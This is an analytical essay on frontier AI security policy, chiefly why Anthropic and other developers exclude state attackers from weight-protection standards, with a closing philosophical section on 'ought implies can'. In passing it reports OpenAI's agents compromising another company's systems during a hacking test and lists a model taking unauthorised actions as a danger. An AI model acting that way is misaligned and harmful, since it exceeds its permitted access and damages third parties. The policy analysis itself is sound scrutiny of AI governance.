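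Karnofsky assumed that companies would push back, which limits what his account can prove. Outsiders could have designed a policy from risk alone, and a company could then have removed whatever it couldn't do. Anthropic's 2024 list of excluded attackers might be the result of such editing. It might equally follow from the risk reasoning, since Karnofsky's own sample commitment from 2024 mentioned only terrorists. He gave no example of a company pushing back over state attackers.

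### What staff thought ASL-3 security meant

Karnofsky reported confusion inside Anthropic about the ASL-3 Security Standard. Some people believed it required preventing even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he called "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Others believed it didn't cover theft by such employees. He thought Anthropic probably met that easier version even without its limits on outgoing data.

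When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025, it justified the change entirely by risk. Karnofsky's account shows that at least one person working on the policy also considered the stricter reading unachievable. That could have been a second good reason for the change, but he did not say it was why the footnote changed.

He had also come to doubt that protecting model weights should be the top security priority, partly because he had learned how hard it is to protect them from the strongest attackers. He worried that Anthropic had concentrated on a few prominent controls and neglected the many small, dull improvements that make a company harder to break into. So even after Anthropic had settled which attackers the standard covered, the difficulty of protecting weights affected where he thought the company should spend its effort.

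### The pressure on the CBRN-4 judgment

Version 2.2 barred Anthropic from training or deploying a model without the required safeguards. People generally took these to include protection against state-backed programmes for any model that passed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years. He thought the company could plausibly build the protection by then only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

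This gave Anthropic a strong reason to conclude that its models had not crossed the thresholds. Saying that one had crossed CBRN-4 could have severely damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's opinion, would have done the public little good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls", but he had felt the pressure himself.

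His account suggests that what a company can achieve could also affect how the line is applied. Even if a policy sets the line based only on risk, somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed it. If a company can't defend against states, the easiest way to comply is to find that states would gain little from the model.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much room there was for judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed the tests most relevant to new biological weapons.

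| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on creative engineering of harmless biological agents | 0.603 | 0.14 for people with PhDs |
| Six computational biology tasks | Passed the lower threshold on all six and the upper threshold on three | None given |
| Bioinformatics problems (tested on Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.732 | 0.623 for human experts |
| PhD-level experts working out how to reconstruct a difficult virus | 5.6 critical failures on average | None given |

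Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not give substantial help to well-resourced weapon makers. That may well be right, because answering questions is far easier than making a weapon, and the virus trial still produced serious mistakes. But the company said it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most, and it called the first test a weak signal. An honest assessor could have decided either way, and pressure is most likely to affect judgments like this.

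Anthropic had treated uncertainty differently at the lower threshold. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed CBRN-3, and by then it had the ASL-3 safeguards ready. At the higher threshold, where it had no such safeguards, it accepted the judgment that its models had not yet crossed it, despite substantial uncertainty. The kind of pressure Karnofsky described would produce this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if the models really were further from the higher threshold. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

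### Karnofsky as a witness

Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it wrote version 1.0. He began advising the company about a year later, around the time version 2.0 first listed targeted state operations as out of scope, and joined full-time in January 2025. He therefore has first-hand knowledge of the ideas behind these policies and of Anthropic's work in 2025. He is a weaker source on why the company wrote the 2024 list as it did. Even his knowledge of 2025 has gaps. In November of that year, he said he did not know why the insider footnote was worded as it was.

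He also wrote the account to defend a change he had championed. His case is stronger if the old goals were sincere but unachievable, because Anthropic would otherwise have been making empty promises or had less reason to drop the goals. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one critic was astonished that so few people discussing the rewrite had mentioned the financial conflict of interest.

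On the other hand, much of what he wrote reflects badly on the company. He says there was pressure to find its models safe, and that staff disagreed about what a published standard meant. Few people defending their employer would volunteer either point, so these are the most credible parts of his account. His statement that nobody made unreasonable calls deserves less weight, because he was part of the process and has a strong motive to believe it.

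According to the account, Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month before Anthropic added CBRN-4 to its policy and three months before it narrowed the insider promise. As a full-time adviser on the policy, he was already arguing for less rigid commitments when the company made both changes. This makes it more likely that feasibility came up in discussions of those changes, though it doesn't show that feasibility decided them.

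### Two standards in one table

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributes this split to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build better defences while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic uses the industry recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

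The two standards ask for very different security.

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help capable teams make new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
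| Automate the work of large research teams | Research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Security roughly at RAND's SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

The recommendations are useful evidence because they are supposed to describe what would keep risk low, whether or not Anthropic can do it alone. For known weapons, Anthropic still did not ask for protection against states. It asked developers to show that stealing the weights would not make individuals or fairly small teams much more dangerous, and suggested precautions such as central control of software updates. These measures are closer to the old ASL-2 security standard than to ASL-3.

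This is the best evidence in the 2026 documents that states were out of scope at the beginners' threshold because of risk rather than difficulty. It has two weaknesses. Anthropic already met the recommendation when it published it, so setting it low had no downside for the company. A small team could also get a copy of weights that a state had stolen, and precautions against opportunistic thieves would not prevent that.

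For new weapons, however, the evidence suggests that biological risk doesn't explain where the line was set. Anthropic recommended SL4 in this case because it wanted to stop "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", but its own plan was still ASL-3. A belief that such attackers would gain little can't explain the difference, because the recommendation applies only to models that would help them.

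Anthropic was fairly open about the reason when it announced the new version. It said that when it wrote the original policy, it recognised that some later safeguards, such as preventing misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time models were that capable. It said it could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

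Under Version 3.0, Anthropic therefore no longer has to stop if a model starts to help state weapons programmes before the company can keep states out. It can continue with ASL-3 security and report that this falls short of its own recommendation. This outcome would be expected if the line was set by what developers could achieve.

Whether a standard was "achievable" depended partly on what Anthropic was willing to give up. Karnofsky wrote that strong protection against the best-resourced states seemed "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". A company could choose to move more slowly, but he opposed doing so alone because he thought some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. Whether that reason is good enough is partly a moral question.

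Even the recommendations may have partly reflected how hard the security would be to achieve. For automated research, Anthropic wanted to prevent catastrophic misuse by anyone, including users "backed by top-tier states". But SL4, as RAND defines it, does not stop those states' top-priority operations. Anthropic partly explained this by saying that states bound by a credible safety regime need not count as threats to one another's weights, so the necessary level depends on who remains outside the regime. It may also have thought SL5 too far off to recommend.

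### What Anthropic now promises about states

Three commitments in version 3.0 depend on competitors. In one, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. In another, Anthropic commits to matching its competitors' overall level of protection, and delaying if it has to, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case.

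Either commitment could in principle require Anthropic to defend against states. But Anthropic defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automated research, so a model that could help a state design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate research would trigger neither.

The remaining commitment has no such condition. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything. Protection against states therefore depends explicitly on cost, since Anthropic would have some obligation to follow a rival that reached SL4 cheaply.

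Anthropic's other promises about state attackers are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Karnofsky said that for each goal, the drafters asked who would have to do the work and whether they thought it was doable. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. For state attackers, Anthropic at first promised only to launch its ambitious security projects, then replaced that promise with more detailed goals in April 2026.

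Karnofsky believed that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews would still push staff to meet such goals. He compared the new approach to a runner who gets a better time by trying to beat a personal record instead of the world record. The comparison may hold for routine security work, but it is less reassuring when the attackers are states, because a system much better than last year's may still be easy for an intelligence service to break into.

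Four revisions followed between April and July 2026, and none added a promise to stop state attackers. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate. Version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews, and version 3.4, the newest, mostly changed reporting rules.

### The narrower threshold for new weapons

Version 3.3, in May 2026, changed which models would require SL4. In February, the threshold had been a model that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic switched to the CB-2 test of whether a model can replace scarce specialists, and lowered the threshold for harm to COVID-19 or worse.

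The threshold became easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. The harder part mattered the following month, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could probably help expert teams but could not replace specialists. Helping expert teams sounds much like the February threshold, but Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of it because that threshold also required the weapons to be far worse than COVID-19.

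Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The change mattered less than it would have under version 2.2, because crossing the threshold no longer meant a pause. But if its next model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to say whether it met its own SL4 recommendation, so it still had some reason to prefer a threshold that the model did not cross.

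The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to keep changing thresholds, or finding other ways to ignore them, when a model technically crosses one but seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He would rather they followed the rules even when that has downsides, especially if a pending event prompts the change. Karnofsky thinks people should judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a looser commitment is worse.

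### How the Risk Reports describe the gap

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover whether the company's models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether the company meets the recommended standard. Anthropic also promised to address any gap between its current security and its recommendations.

In the February report, Anthropic said that its most capable models might have crossed the threshold for known weapons and that it met the security recommendation for that threshold. It judged that no model had crossed the threshold for new weapons, so the SL4 recommendation did not yet apply. By its own account, then, Anthropic met every recommendation that applied, although its security did not cover state-backed attackers.

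The same report gives reason to think those attackers are relevant. Anthropic's main concern about new weapons was moderately well-resourced programmes, and it cited a US government report as credible evidence that some operate in secret. A government that runs such a programme may also have the hackers to steal a model. For new weapons, the only current safeguard Anthropic listed was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities, although Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections because of known weapons.

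Anthropic was blunter in its August report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis by the security blog ai.rud.is, the company again put sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods out of scope, and added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently met a standard that covered them. Anthropic had defended leaving them out in 2024 by predicting that states would gain little, but by 2026 it was describing the exclusion in terms of what any developer had achieved.

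That does not prove difficulty was the original reason, because a company can report that nobody meets a standard without believing anyone needs to meet it. But Anthropic also expected the problem to get worse. It was using more data centres, run by providers with uneven security, and models were improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights would also become more attractive as Anthropic closed other ways of getting unrestricted access to its models.

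The August report listed ten security controls, with caveats on six, but Anthropic redacted the caveats, and ai.rud.is could not tell which controls they concerned. Readers therefore know that there is a gap, but not how large it is. Anthropic also stopped short of saying that its models could replace scarce weapons expertise, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. The SL4 recommendation had still not taken effect.

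Outside review has supplied little of this information. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, one of four threats the report covers. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one sooner, but thezvi noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

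Karnofsky predicted that Risk Reports would be more honest than the old assessments, because a worrying conclusion would no longer have severe consequences for the company. Some early evidence supports him. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming problems that it could have kept to itself. The drawback is that admitting states are a danger no longer obliges Anthropic to stop them, which is also why the admission is easier to make.

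### Was the old policy a promise?

Critics of the rewrite mostly focused on the lost commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, who had earlier questioned Anthropic's security against staff at cloud providers, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to this commitment, and had also told him to hold the company to it.

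Habryka argued that a company has not really committed to pausing if it can change the rule whenever its leaders disagree with it. He thought that if the promise had depended on what competitors did, the policy should have said so directly. Habryka had quoted a commenter's earlier defence of the policy, and that commenter replied that the text did make clear when Anthropic would pause, and that changing the text later was a separate matter.

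Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. But he said his own writing had always relied on eventual regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses. Habryka largely agreed about Karnofsky's statements and said the complaint was about what other employees had said. Karnofsky also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, because this revision had taken him a year.

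Some people asked why Anthropic had not kept the old rules until it had to invoke an escape clause, because invoking it might have alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubted that it would have alarmed anyone. He expected a long period in which a company could no longer show that the risk was low but also could not convince others that it was high. Anthropic had been in that position on biological risk since it activated ASL-3.

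In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Mowshowitz approved of the new text's reference to SL4 and its recommendation to guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Both are part of the recommendations for the industry, however. Anthropic's own plan for insiders is to keep detailed records of its AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour.

How much the old policy shows about Anthropic's motives depends on whether the company would have kept its promise to pause. If it would have, reserving protection against states for ASL-4 was a demanding commitment, which suggests that the company took the risk reasoning seriously. If its leaders would always have changed the rule first, the commitment constrained them little. Karnofsky's belief that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy supports the second view. Yet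 the pressure he described would make little sense if everyone at Anthropic had regarded the rule as empty. Staff seem to have taken the rule seriously enough for it to affect their work, and the company replaced it before any model forced the company to pause or break its promise.

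## Where other developers and regulators drew the line

Anthropic's competitors face the same biological threat but have different security teams, budgets and business plans. If the threat alone determined which attackers a standard should cover, their policies should require similar protection, for similar reasons. The companies mostly agree about which models are dangerous, but they differ a good deal over security. Only Google DeepMind explains in any detail why it does not require more protection against biological misuse.

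### Thresholds and protections compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, and eleven make some commitment to secure model weights. The table below compares six of Anthropic's competitors. The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and the other four describe policies as they stood in 2025.

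| Developer | Biological threshold | Protection for the weights | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices with known weapons. Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or doing the whole job with laboratory tools | High: controls against "external and internal adversaries". Critical: not specified | Novices could cause more terror attacks; no reason for covering or omitting any attacker |
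| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe harm | RAND's SL2, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | The people helped most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Meta | Several scenarios, from small unskilled cells with known weapons to well-resourced groups with new ones | Limited access and protection against hacking; no attackers named | At the top tier, protection as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
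| Microsoft | High: help to medium-skilled people with known weapons, or to PhD-level experts with new ones | High: most cybercrime groups, and insiders | None for omitting states |
| Amazon | Expert-level guidance that lets a non-expert make and use a weapon | Prevention of unauthorised access; no attackers ranked | A thief could remove the safeguards |
| xAI | Test scores, not a description of who would gain | Motivated non-state attackers | None |

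The thresholds are more similar than their wording suggests. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which roughly matches Anthropic's science undergraduate and Microsoft's medium-skilled person. But the companies measure how much a model helps against different baselines, so a borderline model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in 2025, compared it with the online resources of 2023.

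To address the biological threat, none of the six companies specifically promises to stop a state that targets it. The risk explanation predicts this agreement, and so does the achievability explanation, because none of these companies could stop a top-priority state operation either.

Microsoft's policy is more informative because its High tier promises the same protection whether a model helps medium-skilled people with known weapons or experts with new ones. If protection depended on who would benefit, models that help experts should have required more. An expert with a PhD is not a state programme, but is much more like a state's weapons scientists than a beginner is.

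Meta comes closest to stating the achievability explanation. One of its scenarios is a group with extensive resources that speeds up its development of a new biological agent. If a model reached Meta's critical tier and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop development and protect the weights as far as was feasible and commercially practicable. But that limit applies to every kind of attacker, so it does not explain why a company would protect weights against criminals but not states.

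### How independent the policies are

The six judgments are not independent, and a few people may have drawn the line that now appears in many documents. The policies follow an idea from METR that Anthropic was the first to put into practice. OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy as the parallel for two of its internal reports and says Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which dangers to track. Google DeepMind took its security levels from RAND, which had interviewed staff at frontier AI companies.

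Even if the companies did not copy each other, they might agree because they have read the same evidence about pathogens or because they face the same engineering problems. Counting the policies that agree cannot separate these causes. Comparing how one company treats several threats is more useful, because its engineers and budget are the same in every case.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of five dangerous abilities. Most of the levels are RAND's, but Google DeepMind defined "security level 2+" itself. It adds to SL2 measures such as background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and round-the-clock threat hunting.

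| Ability of the model | Level | Google DeepMind's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help less well-resourced actors with CBRN weapons | 2+ | Those who gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Greatly help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but defenders can adapt, so the cost of more security is likely not warranted |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm is slower and society can defend itself, which counts against costly measures |
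| Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 | Theft could have lasting effects, but the model is only part of what produces the speed-up |
| Automate the work of any AI research team at Google | SL4 | Theft could be catastrophic, which justifies substantial costs |

The biological entry is the only one of the five in which Google DeepMind does not mention harm to innovation. It gives only a reason based on risk, which is that the actors who would gain most have low to medium resources, and it doubts they could steal weights as well as RAND's third class of attackers, which includes crime syndicates. This is the clearest support for the risk explanation from any developer in the first table.

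The recommended level also rises with the danger. Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ for pathogen risks and SL4 for a model that could automate its research. If the line depended only on what Google could build, the level should be the same for both. This evidence is limited because the levels are recommendations for the whole field, so Google DeepMind can recommend SL4 without showing that it could reach it. It has also adopted only RAND's goals for each level, not RAND's lists of concrete measures.

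Anthropic considered whether the attackers able to steal a model would gain from it, while Google DeepMind started with the people who would gain and considered whether they could steal it. Neither company's reasoning about biological risk addressed the spread of weights after a state steals them. Yet Google DeepMind warns in the same entry that a leak could be "highly damaging", because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build.

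For hacking, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the model but still recommends only security level 2+. Its argument is partly about risk, because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the harm. It also argues that the burden of keeping states out would probably outweigh the benefit. This second argument is a form of the achievability explanation, although Google DeepMind does not claim that keeping states out would be impossible.

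### The cost of acting alone

Google DeepMind repeatedly says that the value of its security depends on what other companies do. It believes its recommended levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them, and would be "of limited social utility if not". It expects SL4 to slow innovation substantially and says the field as a whole must take on the burden.

A thief needs only one capable model and can take it from the least protected developer. This is as true of criminals as of states, so the argument cannot explain why a standard would cover criminals but leave out states.

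Google DeepMind can accept less security than it recommends if its protection matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. This rule explains why a company might stop where its competitors stop. Suppose two developers both have SL3 security and each trains a model that calls for SL4. If both used this rule, each could cite the other and neither would have to improve. Their similar security levels would then be very little evidence about biological risk.

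OpenAI's version is stricter. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but it must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer, so two companies could not both meet this condition by citing each other.

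### OpenAI's High and Critical standards

OpenAI does not distinguish between states and other attackers. For a model at the High level, it requires layered defences, strict limits on access, simulated attacks and regular outside audits. These controls are meant to work against external and internal adversaries, which could include anyone from an amateur to an intelligence agency. OpenAI presumably had weaker attackers in mind, because it associates High biological capability with terrorism by non-state actors, but it never says that it chose its security controls for this reason. It has made no checkable promise about states, and it has not explicitly excluded them, which it would have to justify.

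OpenAI's Critical level covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out what security such a model would need. OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had. Anthropic similarly left ASL-4 undefined. Both companies left gaps at the point where models would begin to help expert teams, as the achievability explanation predicts. But OpenAI had borrowed from Anthropic's policy, so the two cases are not fully independent evidence.

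In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it complies with European and Californian law. It counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people, whereas the older framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Despite the lower number, the biological thresholds reappear almost word for word as tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI gives more detail about its controls, which include encrypted weights, approval by several people and limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, but it still doesn't name any class of outside attacker.

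Then a model reached the Critical level, for hacking rather than biology. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It introduced stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

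By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, which any intelligence service would want. If the decision to cover state attackers depended on what states stood to gain, OpenAI would have had reason to cover them at this level. *Path to Astra* (2026) lists malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions as the two dangers that OpenAI's safeguards had to cover, but it does not list theft by a state. The omission is only weak evidence about what OpenAI did, because the company may have strengthened its defences against states without saying so publicly.

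The episode is better evidence of how much security measures can burden a developer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's new security requirements. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. The immediate cause was an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a hacking test.

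A leading developer slowed down for security once the danger seemed real enough. A few weeks is much less than the years SL5 might take, but the delay makes it harder to treat a company's usual pace as a fixed limit on what it can achieve. Some of the new controls should also help against thieves. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access. OpenAI did this to contain its models, but it also closes one route for taking weights out.

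In August OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. A revision could specify which attackers OpenAI's security should stop, which the framework does not yet do.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union published a Code of Practice under its AI Act for developers of general-purpose models in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. Those attackers must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and the goal must take account of what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later.

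The Code does not mention states in this list, so it covers them only if a company expects a threat from them. Read literally, that could be stricter than Anthropic's standard, because a leading AI developer can hardly claim that it does not expect foreign intelligence services to be interested in its models. The Code also makes no exception for insiders with access to the weights, whom Anthropic excludes. In practice, though, each company writes its own goal and has plenty of room to decide which attackers it expects.

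The requirement is based more on risk than on difficulty. The security goal depends on the model's capabilities, and a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. The Code makes a concession to practicality by letting a company replace the suggested measures with others that achieve the same aims, but this changes only the means of defence, not the list of attackers. The Code doesn't explain why it names non-state attackers and leaves states to the company's judgment.

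According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. They must also explain how they secure unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company, but the law does not distinguish between those people by skill or employer.

Regulation gives companies another reason to draw similar lines. The 2026 frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI both refer to "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters". The phrase is awkward enough that the two companies are unlikely to have written it independently, and it closely follows a heading in the Code.

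The Code may even have led Google DeepMind to raise its security level for biological risk. The April 2026 update to its framework raised the level for misuse from SL2 to 2+, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The additions cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the same two groups named in the Code. They include vetting staff and checking training data for tampering, which are also in the Code.

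Google DeepMind's stated reason does not call for added protection against well-resourced groups, because it holds that the people who want a biological weapon are unlikely to be capable thieves. Compliance with the law explains the change better than new evidence about biology or a new ability to stop attackers would, though Google DeepMind may simply have become more cautious. A company can therefore move its line for reasons other than biological risk or what developers could achieve.

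### Stein-Perlman's critique of the companies' plans

While version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force, Stein-Perlman argued at AI Lab Watch that no AI company was planning the security its most powerful models would need. The published policies went no further than SL3 or SL4, and Stein-Perlman doubted that the companies would follow even those.

Stein-Perlman's argument is about AI research, not weapons. The models in question would help an AI company as much as making its employees work ten times faster, but might speed up progress only about threefold because progress also depends on computing power. Even so, if a rival could steal the models immediately, the developer could not slow down to make them safe without falling behind.

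Stein-Perlman did not think developers needed SL5 yet, but argued that they should start now on the parts that take longest and leave work that AI will soon speed up until later. Preparing for SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. Stein-Perlman argued that developers were not starting early because SL5 would slow development, and a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors.

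The main claim still fits the current policies. SL4 is the highest level in both Google DeepMind's recommendations and Anthropic's 2026 advice to the industry. OpenAI has not tied its standards to RAND's levels. Stein-Perlman had treated Anthropic's plan for ASL-4 as a possible exception, but found it hard to believe without more detail. Anthropic dropped that plan in its 2026 rewrite.

Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking sounded very high, but Astra has since crossed it. Stein-Perlman also wanted companies to state what security would be appropriate if they did not have to compete, and to admit when they fell short. Anthropic's separate recommendations for the industry now do much of this.

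The critique supports the achievability explanation for the highest security levels, where the companies' own documents also mention cost and competition. It offers little evidence about the line drawn in 2025 over biological risk. A critic who thought strong security was not yet necessary could accept that ASL-3 excluded state attackers and still object that nobody was preparing for the next step.

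Stein-Perlman's remedy was coordination, but a company cannot easily prove to outsiders how secure it is, and better policies would not change that. Each company therefore has reason to suspect that its competitors are skimping on security. Google DeepMind's condition that everyone must adopt SL4 together is hard to meet if nobody can tell who has adopted it.

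## Whether developers can be obliged to do what they cannot

If no AI company can keep a determined state away from its model weights, it seems unfair to criticise Anthropic for promising to stop only other attackers. Anthropic came close to saying this in August 2026, when it wrote that no frontier developer met a standard that covered states. As an argument, the defence has three steps:

1. A developer ought to stop states from stealing its model only if it can.
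2. It cannot.
3. So it has no duty to stop them, and leaving them out of its security standard breaks no duty.

The first premise is a version of the principle philosophers call "ought implies can", though neither the companies nor their critics use that phrase about state attackers.

The premises support only half of the conclusion. If they are true, the developer has no duty to stop state attackers. But it may still have other duties, such as not creating a model it can't protect, and its standard could violate one of them.

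### The principle and its critics

Philosophers usually trace the principle that "ought" implies "can" to Immanuel Kant. According to *Determinism, “Ought” Implies “Can” and Moral Obligation*, they more often treat it as a platitude than argue for it. *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) argues for it in three steps. An obligation to do something gives a person a reason to do it. A reason for action has to be a reason for something the person could do. What people could do is whatever they have both the ability and the opportunity to do. Ability covers skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity means a situation that lets people use their abilities, so even a good chess player can't beat someone who refuses to play.

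The middle step is the easiest to dispute. A smoker who is unable to quit still seems to have a reason to quit, because quitting would be good for them. Vranas replies that, by the same reasoning, someone under nuclear attack would have a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a leading critic of the principle, argued in 1984 that "ought" merely suggests "can" in conversation. Critics like him point out that people naturally go on saying "ought" after the act has become impossible. In one of Vranas's examples, a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9 am boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. When he phones her at 8:57, she can naturally tell him that he ought to be in Boston by 9. Vranas replies that she is probably blaming him, since she could say much the same at 9:01, when nobody thinks he still has a duty to arrive by 9. If he asked what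 he should do now, she would tell him to come back as soon as he can.

Stern argues that the principle "ought implies can" does not justify fitting an account of right and wrong to what agents can manage. According to *Obligation, Ability and the Deduction of Freedom*, Stern holds that the usual arguments support "blame implies can" but not "right implies can".

On the weaker principle, nobody should blame a company for failing to stop an attacker it could not have stopped. But keeping that attacker out could still be the right goal, and a standard could state that goal. Philosophers still dispute principles of this kind. Vranas's later paper, *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, lists nine recent works that object to them.

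Even if Vranas is right, the principle excuses developers less than they might hope, because Vranas uses "can" broadly. In this sense, people can do things that it would be unreasonable to expect of them, even things that would kill them, and things they will probably fail at, such as beating a stronger chess player. So a company can stop a state even if the only way to do it is to halt its own research for years.

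Vranas's principle is about pro tanto obligations, which other reasons may outweigh. A company could therefore accept that it has some duty to stop states from stealing its weights, but argue that the losses from halting outweigh that duty. It would then have to compare those losses with the harm from a theft, a comparison it could avoid by saying that it couldn't stop states.

### Alone, in time and without falling behind

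RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. If that is right, the second premise is true of the most capable states' top-priority operations. Whether it is true of smaller state operations depends on what a company means by "cannot".

| What the company cannot do | Reason to believe it | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop states alone | RAND expected SL5 to need help from the national security community | Ask for that help |
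| Stop them in time | RAND thought the critical SL5 measures might take about five years | Start early, or delay the model |
| Stop them without losing ground to rivals | Even SL4 would slow research | Accept a slower pace, or argue that slowing down would do more harm |

A company that cannot keep out state attackers alone has a real inability, but it still has a duty to seek help. A lack of time makes a company unable to act only if it treats the date of its next model as fixed. Losing ground to rivals does not make a company unable to act, because in Vranas's sense a company can still do what puts it at a great disadvantage.

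Painter (2025) gives an example of this last kind in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Chris Painter is METR's policy director and helps companies write safety policies. Some frontier developers have fewer than 30 employees. Someone told Painter that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean a 30-person team stopping all its other work and moving everyone to security. Such a company could do this, but it might not survive as a business.

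Vranas ties each duty to the abilities a person has at the time. No company could have had SL5 ready by May 2025, so on this principle none had a duty to have it then. But a company could have had a duty in 2023 to begin the slowest work, and the principle does not excuse it for having started late.

A company can make an attack more expensive even if it can't reliably stop the attacker, so being unable to guarantee that the attack will fail doesn't remove a duty to raise the expense. In 2023 Anthropic promised only that a state could not steal its model weights without significant expense.

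### The duty not to hold what one cannot protect

Vranas begins with a student who promised a paper by 9 am but went to the cinema the night before instead of writing it. At 8:57 the student tells the professor that ought implies can, so there is no longer a duty to hand in the paper. The professor replies that this would make a joke of morality, because people could escape any duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it.

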